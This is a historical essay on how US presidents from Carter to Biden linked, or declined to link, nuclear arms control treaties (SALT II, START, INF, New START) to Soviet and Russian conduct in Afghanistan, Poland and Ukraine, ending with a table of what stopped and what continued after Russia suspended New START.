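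On January 3, Carter asked Byrd to "delay consideration" of the treaty on the Senate floor, in a statement that his press secretary read to reporters (White House, 1980). He said he still believed that ratification was in the national security interest, but that the invasion had made considering the treaty "inappropriate at this time". The delay was to last while he and Congress assessed Soviet intentions and dealt with the crisis. He set no date for returning to the treaty and no specific condition for Moscow to meet.

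Howard Baker, the Senate's Republican leader, said that an administration that had rejected linkage had now "embraced linkage in a lavish way". Gary Hart, a Colorado Democrat, thought Carter had simply counted votes. One Democrat told Mohr that the party also wanted to prevent the Republicans from claiming to have forced a withdrawal. The private minutes mostly support Hart, because Carter's advisers discussed votes and allied opinion and did not propose withholding the treaty to punish Moscow.

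But Carter's public wording gave Baker some justification. In his statement of January 3, Carter gave the invasion as the reason for the delay and did not mention votes. By June, three members of Brzezinski's staff were telling him that the administration had "always" explained the delay as a lack of political support at home and never as a direct response to Soviet behavior (Molander, Thomson and Ermath (1980), in *Memorandum From Roger Molander, James Thomson, and Fritz Ermath*). That simplified what Carter had announced. Edmund Muskie, who had replaced Vance as secretary of state, was himself asking whether arms control without linkage was still the policy.

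### The other sanctions

Carter used other measures to penalize the Soviet Union. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)* (1980) listed 26 decisions from the January 2 meeting. Most of them cut back export licenses, fishing allocations, official visits, or the number of Soviet diplomats and journalists in the United States. Talks on a nuclear test ban, chemical weapons and troop reductions in Europe were to continue, although the administration postponed a meeting on conventional arms sales.

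Cutting grain sales was the most expensive measure. The Soviet Union expected to buy about 25 million tons, and the United States had agreed to sell only 8 million. Vance argued for stopping the rest because he did not believe the allies would impose economic penalties otherwise. Vice President Walter Mondale worried about the farmers. Carter announced the cut on January 4, along with curbs on technology sales and fishing. He hesitated longer over boycotting the Moscow Olympics. Christopher thought a boycott would go too far, while Brown thought the Soviet leaders cared more about the Games than about grain. Carter said the idea sent "cold chills down his spine", but the United States and dozens of other countries stayed away that summer.

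Carter told the meeting he was convinced that the Soviet Union would not pull out of Afghanistan. He wanted these measures to influence Soviet behavior over the following ten to twenty years by making the leaders see that they had made a major mistake.

The Soviet leaders kept their troops in Afghanistan. At the Politburo meeting of January 17, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko reported that NATO was not united on sanctions and that Argentina, Brazil and Canada disagreed with Washington about grain, according to the transcript (CPSU Politburo (1980)). He had an interest in reassuring his colleagues, since he had helped to manage the intervention, but he was right that other countries would sell grain. Eleven days later the Politburo approved a "balanced and firm line" toward Washington and agreed to do more to exploit its differences with France and West Germany, according to the document in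 the Bukovsky Archive's *Soviet Interests post Invasion* (2016). Ronald Reagan, who defeated Carter in November 1980, lifted the grain embargo in April 1981. The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. By then almost 15,000 had died there (Gregory, in *Lenin's Brain*).

Whether Carter achieved his longer-term aim is harder to judge. Soviet leaders did not invade Poland when a mass workers' movement challenged its government in 1980 and 1981. Fear of further sanctions may have contributed, but the burden of fighting in Afghanistan was a reason for caution anyway.

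Delaying SALT II was an especially weak way to put pressure on Moscow. Soviet leaders could see from American newspapers that the treaty might have failed even without the invasion. Carter had also said publicly that ratification would benefit the United States, so by his own account he was withholding something both sides wanted. Moscow could have revived the treaty only by changing American senators' minds, and even withdrawing from Afghanistan would not have guaranteed that.

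### Keeping the limits without the treaty

Both governments nevertheless pledged to respect the treaty's limits. International law already gave them a modest duty to do so, because a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. In 1980 Carter went further and announced that the United States would comply with the treaty as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement.

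The Federation of American Scientists had predicted this outcome in February 1979, four months before the signing. It noted that both sides were observing the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, even though the Senate had never taken it up. The group expected both sides to observe SALT II without ratification too, because the agreement stopped neither power from doing much that it actively wanted to do. Doves often called SALT II a sham for that reason, and the group pointed out that the same weakness made it easy to keep.

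American intelligence agencies continued to monitor Soviet compliance "as if the agreement were in effect", according to the June 1980 staff memorandum to Brzezinski. They had noticed that the Soviet Union was encrypting telemetry from tests of a new submarine missile, and the staff suggested raising the matter with Moscow. The staff also prepared for an attempt to ratify the treaty after the November election, in the best case by the spring of 1981.

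After losing that election, Carter met Reagan on November 20 and listed the advantages of honoring SALT II's terms until ratification, as the Office of the Historian recounts from Carter's memoirs. Reagan had criticized SALT during the campaign and never asked the Senate to take up the treaty, but he kept its limits. In May 1982 he promised not to undermine the SALT agreements if Moscow showed equal restraint, and the Soviet government again agreed. He had a practical reason to do so, since the Soviet Union was producing missiles quickly and its largest, the SS-18, could probably have carried more than the ten warheads allowed.

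Staying within the SALT II limits sometimes required the United States to give up weapons. In 1985 a new submarine, the Alaska, was about to begin sea trials. Its 24 launch tubes for missiles with MIRVs would have put the United States 14 over the ceiling of 1,200. In June Reagan decided to retire an older submarine with 16 tubes, which brought the total down to 1,198. He did this even though the unratified treaty could not be enforced in court and he had already accused Moscow of violating its own commitment.

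### The American breach of 1986

One American accusation concerned the SS-25, a mobile Soviet missile with a single warhead. The treaty allowed the Soviet Union one new type of missile, and it had already declared the SS-24 as that type. Moscow described the SS-25 as a modernized version of the older SS-13. The treaty permitted modernization if a missile's main measurements changed by no more than 5 percent, but American officials thought the SS-25 differed from the SS-13 by far more than that. They also accused Moscow of encrypting too much telemetry, which made such measurements harder to check, and of holding more launchers and bombers than it had when the treaty was signed in 1979.

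These charges varied in strength. The one about the SS-25 depended partly on how much the older SS-13 could lift, which the two sides disputed. Moscow did encrypt its signals extensively, but the treaty banned only encryption that impeded verification, so Moscow could claim that the remaining signals were enough to verify compliance.

In late May 1986 Reagan announced that he would base decisions about American strategic forces on the Soviet threat and no longer on the SALT limits. He cited three reports to Congress on Soviet noncompliance and Moscow's failure to join in what he called truly mutual restraint. He said he expected no appreciable growth in the number of American strategic weapons. The United States remained within the ceilings for another six months.

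The United States exceeded one of the SALT II limits on November 28, 1986, when the Air Force put into service its 131st B-52 bomber equipped with cruise missiles. Together with 1,190 launchers for missiles with MIRVs, this brought the total to 1,321, one over the limit. The treaty would have expired eleven months earlier even if the Senate had consented to it. The Soviet government condemned the move and said in December that it would keep to the limits for the time being.

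Reagan did not make the decision depend on a Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan, although Soviet troops were still fighting there. In June 1985 he had made American restraint depend on comparable Soviet restraint and on Moscow's active pursuit of reductions in the Geneva missile talks. Moscow could have met both demands through its weapons programs and its conduct in the arms talks, so the disagreement was within arms control and not linked to a wider dispute.

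### What Carter withheld

Carter's request of January 1980 stopped the ratification of SALT II but left the rest of the SALT arrangements in place. His administration still observed the limits, and each side's satellites kept photographing the other's missile fields. The Standing Consultative Commission, which the two governments had set up under SALT I to discuss compliance, kept meeting.

The failure to ratify SALT II still had drawbacks. The Soviet Union did not have to cut roughly 270 launchers and bombers, and the two sides did not have to update their agreed figures at each session of the commission, although the United States had never relied on those figures for verification. The commission also became less useful, but for other reasons. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, finds that it was particularly active under Carter, but that Reagan's first administration heavily played down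 its role and public allegations of Soviet cheating made useful discussion harder. SALT II gave neither side a right to inspect the other's bases, so Carter and Brezhnev had no inspections to suspend over Afghanistan.

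## Missile talks under Reagan, 1981 to 1988

Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981 with no strategic arms talks under way. He had campaigned against SALT II, and Soviet troops were still fighting in Afghanistan. At first he sounded closer to Nixon than to Carter on linkage. Nine days into his term, Reagan (1981) said in *First Press Conference* that negotiators could not agree on reductions without considering "all the other things that are going on". "In other words," he added, "I believe in linkage." Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan seven years later when he brought into force a treaty that abolished a class of missiles.

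### Poland and the late start of START

One of the two negotiations facing Reagan's government in 1981 concerned intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), land-based missiles that could cross Europe but not the Atlantic. The Soviet Union had been deploying one such missile, the mobile SS-20, since 1977. In December 1979 the NATO allies decided to station 572 American Pershing II and cruise missiles in Western Europe from 1983, and to offer Moscow talks on limiting such weapons in the meantime. The talks opened in Geneva on November 30, 1981. The United States proposed the "zero option", under which it would cancel its deployment if Moscow scrapped its intermediate-range missiles.

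The other negotiation would cover long-range weapons. Reagan wanted cuts instead of ceilings, so his administration renamed SALT the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks, or START. In a speech on November 18, 1981, which Past Daily reproduces, he proposed opening the talks "as soon as possible next year".

On December 13 Poland's communist government declared martial law and interned thousands of members of Solidarity, the independent trade union. Reagan held Moscow responsible. He suspended Soviet airline flights to the United States, blocked exports of oil and gas equipment, and delayed the START talks. In January 1982 Walter Stoessel, a senior State Department official, told Ambassador Dobrynin over lunch that he saw no prospect of fixing a date for the talks "in present circumstances", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record*. Stoessel said the situation in Poland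 had also made a summit impossible. Washington demanded an end to martial law, the release of prisoners, and talks between the government, the Church and Solidarity.

Dobrynin rejected all three demands and seemed untroubled by the delay to START. He expected an agreement to take three or four years anyway. He suggested that the two governments simply record that they were observing the existing limits, and Stoessel replied that the Senate would resent being bypassed. If Dobrynin's calm was genuine, withholding a date for the talks put little pressure on Moscow.

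The INF talks continued despite the dispute over Poland. Haig, Reagan's first secretary of state, wrote in the memoir extract *Alexander Haig* that he told Soviet officials at every meeting that all progress depended on their behavior toward Poland. But in January 1982 he was stressing that the INF talks would continue in all but the most exceptional circumstances, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Missile-curb talks resume in Geneva*. He did warn that Moscow would "bear responsibility" if its actions in Poland damaged the prospects for arms control, according to NZPA-Reuter's *European arms talks resume*. The exception for INF made sense because European governments had promised their voters negotiations alongside the new missiles, and breaking off the talks would have made the missiles harder to deploy.

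Poland was only one reason for the delay to START. Eugene Rostow, Reagan's choice to run the arms control agency, had told senators in mid-1981 that the administration would not be ready until March 1982. After March had passed, Janice Castro reported in Time that it still had no position. Officials had not decided how deep the cuts should be, or whether to count launchers or throw weight, the load a missile can carry. Poland therefore probably delayed START by a few months at most.

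Public pressure helped end the delay. Large protest movements in Europe and the United States called for a freeze on nuclear weapons, and 32 senators signed a milder resolution for a freeze at equal and much lower levels. On May 9 Reagan proposed cutting each side to 5,000 warheads on 850 missiles. START opened on June 29, 1982, although Poland was still under martial law and Moscow had met none of the three demands.

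The Reagan administration was negotiating on strategic arms despite Soviet conduct in Afghanistan and Poland. In *Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START)*, Wrenn (1982), a Congressional Research Service analyst, called this a significant departure from using arms control as a carrot and stick. He thought the change would probably last only until a new Soviet action provoked strong public condemnation in the United States.

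### The Korean airliner

On September 1, 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, a Boeing 747 that had strayed into Soviet airspace on its way to Seoul. All 269 people aboard died, including an American congressman. The Soviet government at first denied that its pilot had fired.

Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted to stop all contacts. George Shultz, who had replaced Haig in 1982, was due to meet Foreign Minister Gromyko in Madrid within days, and Weinberger argued that the United States should cancel. In his memoirs, which the Office of the Historian quotes, Shultz says others in the administration cited Nixon and Kissinger's linkage as a reason not to move forward in any area. By September 3, the administration had decided to keep the meeting and stay in both sets of missile talks.

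Reagan met Paul Nitze, his INF negotiator, the same day and told him to keep seeking an agreement. The next session in Geneva opened "a scant five days" after the attack, according to Time's *Reagan and Andropov joust over arms control*. On September 21 the White House announced that Nitze had new proposals to offer (Reagan Library, 1983). Reagan described continuing the arms talks as "one of my first decisions" after the attack.

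Reagan punished Moscow for its conduct but kept arms control out of the punishment. He refused to renew an agreement on transport cooperation and suspended negotiations on new consulates and cultural exchanges. Senator Strom Thurmond suggested expelling Soviet intelligence officers, but Reagan and Shultz thought Moscow's retaliation would hurt the United States more.

Conservatives outside the government thought this was too little. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, complained in *The KAL 007 Massacre* of "tough talk but modest actions" and said that Washington would ultimately need a tougher response. It also argued that Soviet lying about the airliner raised doubts about arms control agreements. Unlike Nixon, Heritage treated Soviet behavior elsewhere as evidence of whether Moscow would keep its word. Better verification could answer part of that objection, and Heritage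 did ask for "ironclad" procedures.

In The Foreign Service Journal (2011), Shultz argued that linkage could encourage Moscow to do something bad so that it could offer to stop in exchange for something it wanted. He also argued that when Moscow did something good, linkage put pressure on Washington to accept Moscow's wrongdoing elsewhere. He added that meeting an opponent was not a sign of weakness. The Madrid meeting was unfriendly, and at one point Gromyko started to walk out.

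Shultz exaggerated the contrast with Carter when he said Carter had "shut down everything", including arms negotiations. Carter had kept several of those going. Reagan also had a practical reason to continue the talks in September 1983. The new missiles were due in Europe that autumn, and the allied governments that had to accept them needed to show that Washington was still trying to make them unnecessary. It is hard to know whether Reagan would have been so firm without that deadline.

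### The Soviet walkout

The first American cruise missiles reached Britain in mid-November 1983, and on November 22 West Germany's parliament voted to go ahead with the Pershing II. The next day Yuli Kvitsinsky, the Soviet negotiator, ended the INF talks in a 25-minute meeting, according to Time's *A Soviet Walkout*. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, then called further participation "impossible" and announced military countermeasures, including ending a Soviet moratorium on new medium-range missiles in Europe and placing shorter-range missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

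The walkout spread to other talks. The Christian Science Monitor's *Arms control chronology* records that START held its last session on December 8 and the talks on troop numbers in Central Europe adjourned a week later, both without a date for the next session. The troop talks were due to resume in March 1984, but START did not resume. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, the American negotiator Edward Rowny recalled that his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Karpov, had told him the Soviet side would not return until the INF problem was resolved.

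The linkage here was between weapons issues and involved no war or human rights dispute. Moscow left talks on the missiles it objected to, and Karpov then tied one nuclear negotiation to another. But this stoppage lasted more than 15 months, longer than any delay that Washington imposed over Poland or the airliner.

On the day of the walkout, Reagan said that the United States would "never walk away from the negotiating table", in a statement now held at the Reagan Library. This claim was less convincing for START, since he had declined to set a date for those talks less than two years earlier. Still, his government wanted to resume negotiations. *America's Cold Warrior* describes a presidential directive of October 26, 1984, ordering officials to look for ways to restart talks on nuclear weapons and open talks on space. The Soviet leaders may also have been waiting for the American election,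 which Reagan won easily in November.

Shultz and Gromyko settled the terms for new talks in Geneva in January 1985. By Rowny's account, the Soviet side would return only if the talks also covered the ABM Treaty and weapons in space. Moscow was worried about the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which Reagan had announced in March 1983 to develop defenses, some of them in orbit, against ballistic missiles. The new Nuclear and Space Talks opened on March 12, 1985, the day after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. The walkout had failed in its main purpose, since the American missiles stayed in Europe and more were arriving, but it had helped Moscow get SDI onto the agenda.

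### The Daniloff affair

In late August 1986 the FBI arrested Gennadi Zakharov, a Soviet employee of the United Nations, for spying. A week later the KGB seized Nicholas Daniloff, an American reporter in Moscow, on what Washington considered an invented charge. On September 19 Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, brought Reagan a letter in which Gorbachev proposed an early meeting in London or Iceland. Reagan would not accept while Moscow held Daniloff. The negotiators in Geneva, who had opened a new round the day before, continued their talks.

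Daniloff flew out on September 29, and Zakharov left the United States the next day. Moscow also agreed to release the dissident Yuri Orlov. Reagan then announced that he would meet Gorbachev in Reykjavik on October 11. He had delayed a summit by less than two weeks and got what he asked for, although conservatives complained that he had traded a spy for a hostage. His demand was specific and Moscow could meet it, as with Berlin in 1971, and Gorbachev badly wanted the meeting.

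### Tying and untying the Reykjavik package

At Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev tentatively agreed to remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe over five years, with each side keeping 100 warheads on such missiles elsewhere, and to halve their strategic weapons. But Gorbachev made everything depend on confining SDI to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and they left without a deal.

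Gorbachev's package counted as linkage between weapons issues, since the same negotiators were already discussing all three subjects in Geneva. Moscow also had the military argument that cuts in missiles would make American defenses more valuable, because a defense that could not stop a full Soviet attack might still cope with one from a much smaller force. Soviet leaders also feared the cost of competing. Hoover Institution papers on the preparations for Reykjavik contain a warning that the arms race was "already at the limit of our possibilities".

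This argument applied much less well to the missiles in Europe, which were not aimed at the United States. For a few days after Reykjavik, some Soviet officials suggested that a separate agreement on them might be possible. A spokesman then ruled it out, saying "we cannot divide this package", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Moscow Bars Separate Euromissile Pact*.

In February 1987 a group of prominent Americans, including Kissinger and Vance, visited Moscow. According to Soviet records published by the National Security Archive (2019), they told Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, that no further progress was possible under the package approach and urged him to negotiate each issue separately. On February 25, Alexander Yakovlev, an adviser to Gorbachev, sent Gorbachev a long analysis of the visit.

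The Politburo discussed the package that month. In the National Security Archive's copy of the minutes, Gromyko suggested removing the SS-20s from the package. He admitted that this "would be a step backwards", but he wanted a partial agreement and did not expect Washington to accept a comprehensive one. Yegor Ligachev, another senior member, also proposed acting on the medium-range missiles at once. Gorbachev suspected Reagan of trying to secure political approval for SDI that would outlast his presidency.

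On February 28, 1987, Gorbachev offered a separate agreement on medium-range missiles in Europe. Yuli Vorontsov, the chief Soviet negotiator, gave the Americans a text that appears in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* (1987). It proposed concluding the agreement "without delay" on the terms from Reykjavik, but strategic cuts would still depend on keeping weapons out of space. According to a report in Papers Past, Gorbachev also dropped an earlier demand that Britain and France freeze their nuclear forces. The offer would eliminate 243 Soviet SS-20s in Europe, with three warheads each, and 316 American missiles, with one warhead each.

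Reagan welcomed the end of the linkage and told his negotiators to present a draft treaty the next day, according to his statement at the Reagan Library (1987). The Associated Press' *Several European Nations Applaud Soviet Missile Offer* (1987) reported that West Germany's foreign minister said Gorbachev had removed "the main obstacle".

The two sides still had to settle some awkward details. Washington wanted the option to convert its Pershing IIs into shorter-range missiles by removing a stage. Vorontsov asked how anyone could tell the difference. Nitze suggested avoiding such complications by also eliminating the shorter-range missiles and the last 100 warheads on each side. Gorbachev accepted both ideas later that year, and he and Reagan signed the INF Treaty in Washington on December 8, 1987.

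The two governments finished the INF Treaty a little over nine months after Gorbachev stopped making it conditional on limits to SDI. He had little to gain by withholding it, because Reagan had already shown that he would rather give up both missile deals than accept those limits. The strategic talks remained tied to space weapons until Moscow dropped that condition in September 1989, and the two governments signed START I in July 1991. START I was a more complicated treaty, so the link to SDI probably explains only part of why it took longer.

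### An inspection treaty during the war

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Each side had three years to destroy its stock. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

Under the treaty, inspectors first visited the other side's declared sites to check the initial count. They then watched missiles being destroyed and confirmed that bases had closed. Each side could also make short-notice visits to places on an agreed list, up to 20 a year at first and fewer later. The inspectors named the site only after landing in the country, and their hosts then had nine hours to take them there. Each side also kept inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah.

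Reagan said the Soviet Union would permit on-site inspections "for the first time", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Treaty Fears Groundless, Reagan Says*. This was slightly wrong, because a 1986 agreement on military exercises in Europe had already allowed some. But no earlier nuclear arms treaty between the two countries had let inspectors onto missile bases. Either government could now turn inspectors away over an unrelated dispute.

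The treaty's ratification coincided with the start of the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan. Gorbachev announced in February 1988 that Soviet troops would start leaving in May if negotiators in Geneva reached a settlement, which they did in April. The first units left on May 15. Two days later the Senate began its debate on the treaty, and on May 27 it consented to ratification by 93 votes to five. Reagan and Gorbachev exchanged the ratification documents in Moscow on June 1, when most of the roughly 100,000 Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan.

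### Why Afghanistan stopped one treaty and not the other

The change in Soviet leadership is the most obvious explanation, but it doesn't explain why Reagan negotiated. Carter was dealing with the men who had just ordered the invasion of Afghanistan, while Gorbachev was trying to end the war. Moscow had agreed to leave by the time senators voted on the INF Treaty, so they could no longer argue for delaying it until Moscow did. But Reagan had opened START with Brezhnev in 1982, and he signed the INF Treaty two months before Gorbachev set a date for leaving.

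Senators also had a better treaty to vote on. In 1981 Reagan had complained that SALT II permitted a buildup and gave the United States no way to check how many warheads a missile carried. The INF Treaty abolished the missiles it covered and required the Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many as the United States. Because the permitted number was zero, finding a single missile after the deadline would prove a violation. Critics still had serious objections, mostly about Europe, where they feared that removing the missiles would leave NATO exposed to larger Soviet conventional forces. Nixon and Kissinger made this argument together in April 1987 and wanted conditions about conventional forces, which again linked one kind of weapon to another.

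Reagan was also well placed to deal with the right. Some activists turned on him, including Howard Phillips of the Conservative Caucus, who called him a "useful idiot" for Soviet propaganda. Such charges were hard to sustain because Reagan had greatly increased military spending and was sending anti-aircraft missiles to the Afghan resistance. Senators could oppose the Soviet war by supporting that aid instead of voting against the treaty. Democrats held 54 seats and mostly wanted arms control, so Reagan needed only about 13 of the 46 Republicans. Only four Republicans voted no, including Gordon Humphrey of New Hampshire, a leading advocate of the Afghan resistance.

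SALT II was awaiting a Senate vote when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, whereas the invasion was more than eight years old when the Senate approved the INF Treaty in 1988. But time alone is a weak explanation for the different outcomes, because the Soviet downing of a Korean airliner caused fresh outrage in 1983 and the missile talks still resumed within a week.

The difference in 1983 was that no treaty was before the Senate. Reagan could keep negotiators in Geneva on his own authority, even against his defense secretary's advice, but he could not have made 67 senators vote for a treaty that September. The INF Treaty faced no comparable shock in the spring of 1988. If it had, its merits and Reagan's reputation would probably have prevented its defeat, but perhaps not a long delay.

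## New START from Crimea to suspension and expiry

The INF Treaty let inspectors onto nuclear missile bases, and New START later made their visits routine. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, when relations between Washington and Moscow were improving. Russia annexed Crimea three years after the treaty took effect, but inspectors kept visiting both countries' bases for six more years, until the coronavirus pandemic interrupted their work. Russia refused to let them return after it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

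### How the inspections worked

Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, ten could be at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers. The other eight were for sites that held only non-deployed weapons, such as missiles in storage.

At a missile or submarine base, the hosts first declared how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, but the inspectors had to be able to count them. Because the inspectors chose after hearing the declaration, the hosts had to assume that any figure they gave might be checked.

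Inspecting even ten missiles a year would probably have exposed large-scale cheating. If one deployed missile in ten carried more warheads than Russia had declared, inspectors picking ten missiles a year at random would have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one false declaration within a year and about an 88 percent chance within two. If only one missile in a hundred carried extra warheads, the chance would fall to about 10 percent a year. These figures are only illustrative, because inspectors had to choose a base before they chose a missile.

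Each side made all 18 inspections it was allowed in 2011, the treaty's first year, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* of May 2012, and by then they had exchanged more than 2,300 notifications. They exchanged full databases every March and September. By the State Department's count, they carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic, close to the maximum the treaty allowed.

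### What continued after Crimea

The Obama administration kept implementing New START in 2014 while Western governments cut off a good deal of other cooperation with Russia. The other members of the G8 suspended Russia from the group, and NATO halted practical civilian and military cooperation with it. The Pentagon called off joint exercises and bilateral meetings. The United States and the European Union then restricted Russian banks, arms companies and imports of oil technology.

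Russia was also selective about which nuclear cooperation it cut back. It ended most joint work with the United States on guarding nuclear material at Russian sites. In October 2016 it suspended an agreement under which each country would dispose of 34 tons of weapons-grade plutonium. Moscow's terms for resuming included an end to American sanctions, compensation for the damage they had done, and fewer American troops in Eastern Europe. Putin linked a nuclear agreement to a wider dispute, but he chose one that did not limit either side's deployed weapons.

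The United States broke off talks with Russia over a ceasefire in Syria on the day that Putin suspended the plutonium agreement. In April 2017 American missiles struck a Syrian air base, and Russia announced that it was suspending a line the two militaries used to avoid collisions over Syria. In March 2018 the United States expelled 60 Russian officials over the poisoning of a former Russian spy in England, and Russia expelled 60 Americans in return. The month before, both governments had met New START's limits by the February 5 deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service.

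One reason the treaty survived these years is that both sides wanted the information it provided. American inspectors could count Russian warheads, and Russian inspectors could check an American force that had more room to add warheads. The treaty was already in force, so neither government needed a new vote to continue it. Russia also had less to gain by refusing inspections than it would in 2022, because Obama would not send Ukraine lethal weapons and there were no large American arms deliveries to stop.

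### The pandemic and the extension

The two governments paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic but continued to exchange data and notifications. The treaty was due to expire in February 2021. President Donald Trump's first administration wanted a broader agreement that included China and did not accept Russia's offer to extend the treaty unchanged.

Joe Biden took office 16 days before the treaty was due to expire. On his second day, the White House offered a five-year extension while ordering intelligence reviews of a Russian hacking campaign and the poisoning of Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader. The two governments agreed to the extension on February 3. The treaty already provided for one extension, so Biden did not need another Senate vote, and senators angry about Navalny could not hold it up.

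Biden and Putin met in Geneva in June 2021 and agreed to start a strategic stability dialogue. It was meant to prepare for an agreement to replace New START, though it was not a formal negotiation. Podvig (2024), in *Restoring Russian-U.S. Arms Control*, writes that the delegations met only three times before February 2022. By the last of these meetings, Moscow had published draft treaties that would have barred NATO from expanding further and required it to pull its forces back from Eastern Europe, and Russia's demands took up much of the discussion.

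### From halted talks to refused inspections

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022, and Washington responded with negative linkage by pausing the dialogue. But the United States withheld only talks. Five days after the invasion, both governments published updated figures for their forces, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, and they kept sending each other data and notifications. In the September 2022 figures, the last that Russia supplied, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, and the United States declared 1,420.

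The two governments were also discussing how to resume inspections. Washington said it had been ready to receive Russian inspectors since June. On August 8, after the United States gave notice of a planned inspection, Russia said it would not allow inspections at its nuclear weapons facilities. Moscow argued that Western sanctions and travel restrictions gave the Americans an unfair advantage by keeping Russian inspectors from getting visas and flights.

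American officials answered that Russian inspectors had the visas they needed and could travel on their own aircraft by usable routes or on commercial flights. Russia's argument would have been stronger if it had tried to send a team and failed, but according to the US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), it had not given notice of any inspection since February 25, 2020. The closure of Western airspace to Russian planes was a real obstacle, but the two sides could have worked around it if Moscow had wanted to.

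In September Washington set its own condition, saying it would negotiate a successor to New START only if inspections resumed (Bugos, *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*, Arms Control Association, 2022). The condition stayed within arms control, since Russia could have met it by admitting inspectors to its bases.

The treaty's joint body for such disputes, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, was due to meet in Cairo in late November 2022, for the first time in a year, with inspections on the agenda. Russia called off the meeting at the last minute, and Russian officials said the order had come from the highest "political level", according to Bugos in *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (2023).

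At the end of January 2023, the State Department told Congress that Russia was not complying with the treaty. It said Russia had misused a provision for exempting facilities from inspection and had failed to reschedule the Cairo meeting within 45 days. Both charges concerned verification, and the department did not accuse Russia of exceeding the treaty's limits. But it said the lack of inspections threatened its ability to verify how many warheads Russia had deployed.

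### Putin's reasons for the suspension

Putin announced the suspension on February 21, 2023, in a speech to parliament three days before the first anniversary of the invasion. He stressed that Russia was not withdrawing from the treaty. His main complaint was that the United States and NATO openly wanted to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia in Ukraine. The Foreign Ministry made the linkage explicit the same day, saying that arms control was "inseparable from the geopolitical, military, and strategic reality".

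Putin also objected to the inspections. Ukrainian drones had struck bases for Russia's strategic bombers in December 2022, and Moscow said the United States had given technical and intelligence help for such attacks. NATO had then called on Russia to readmit American inspectors, a request Moscow called "openly cynical". The objection to inspections was his most serious, since a country at war has good reason to keep its enemy's backer away from bases under attack. But it does not explain why Russia first refused inspections, four months before those strikes.

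He also argued that NATO's statement amounted to a request to join the treaty, and that Russia therefore needed a clear idea of how to count British and French nuclear weapons before talks could resume. Moscow had for years wanted both countries involved in future agreements, but it had signed New START without them and extended it in 2021.

Russia also complained that the United States had stopped counting 56 submarine missile launch tubes and 41 B-52 bombers after converting them so that they could no longer carry nuclear arms. Moscow said it could not confirm that the conversions were genuine, and its Foreign Ministry called this a "material breach" of the treaty. If Russia was right, the United States was almost 100 over the limit of 800 launchers and bombers. Washington replied that it had shown Russia the converted items and that Russian inspectors could examine them as the treaty allowed.

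Putin also accused the United States of considering a new nuclear weapons test and told Russian officials to be ready to conduct one if the United States did.

Russia extended the treaty in 2021 despite the dispute over converted weapons and the British and French arsenals. The full-scale war and Western support for Ukraine were new when it suspended the treaty. Andrey Baklitskiy, a Russian arms control researcher whom Bugos quotes, concluded that New START was suspended "because relations are bad" and that the decision was political.

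### A treaty without a suspension clause

New START had no suspension clause, and neither did the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty or START I. Such a clause would have weakened verification, because a government could have shut out inspectors for a few months, changed its forces and then let the inspectors back in. A government that withdraws, by contrast, has to give notice and loses the other side's promise to keep the limits.

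Even when a treaty does not mention suspension, international law allows a state to suspend it over a material breach by the other party, which is why the Foreign Ministry used that phrase. Another ground is a fundamental change of circumstances, and Moscow also argued that circumstances had changed since 2010. But a state cannot rely on a change that results from its own breach of an obligation to the other party, and Washington could reply that Russia had caused the change by invading Ukraine.

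In March 2023 the United States told Russia that the suspension was legally invalid and that the treaty still bound Russia, but no court was going to settle the question. Both governments had suspended arms control treaties before. Russia suspended the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2007, and the United States suspended its obligations under the INF Treaty in February 2019, six months before withdrawing.

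### What stopped and what continued

On February 28, 2023, Russia formally notified the United States of the suspension and stopped sending treaty notifications. The United States responded in stages. When Russia missed the March data exchange, the United States withheld its own data, but in May it published its totals for the categories the treaty limits. On June 1 it took three more measures, which it described as proportionate and reversible.

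| Part of the arrangement | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on weapons | Promised to keep them until the treaty expired | Kept them |
| Inspections | Refused from August 2022 | Revoked Russian inspectors' visas in June 2023 |
| Data twice a year | Stopped in March 2023 | Stopped in March 2023 |
| Treaty notifications | Stopped in February 2023 | Stopped in June 2023 |
| Missile test data (telemetry) | Would not meet to agree on exchanges | Stopped providing it in June 2023 |
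| Joint commission | Refused to meet | Proposed an emergency session in March 2023 |
| Notices of missile launches | Continued | Continued |

The launch notices continued because they came under a separate 1988 agreement. Each country uses them to let the other know that a missile it is about to detect is only a test. This protects both from a false alarm, so withholding the notices would have put Russia itself at risk.

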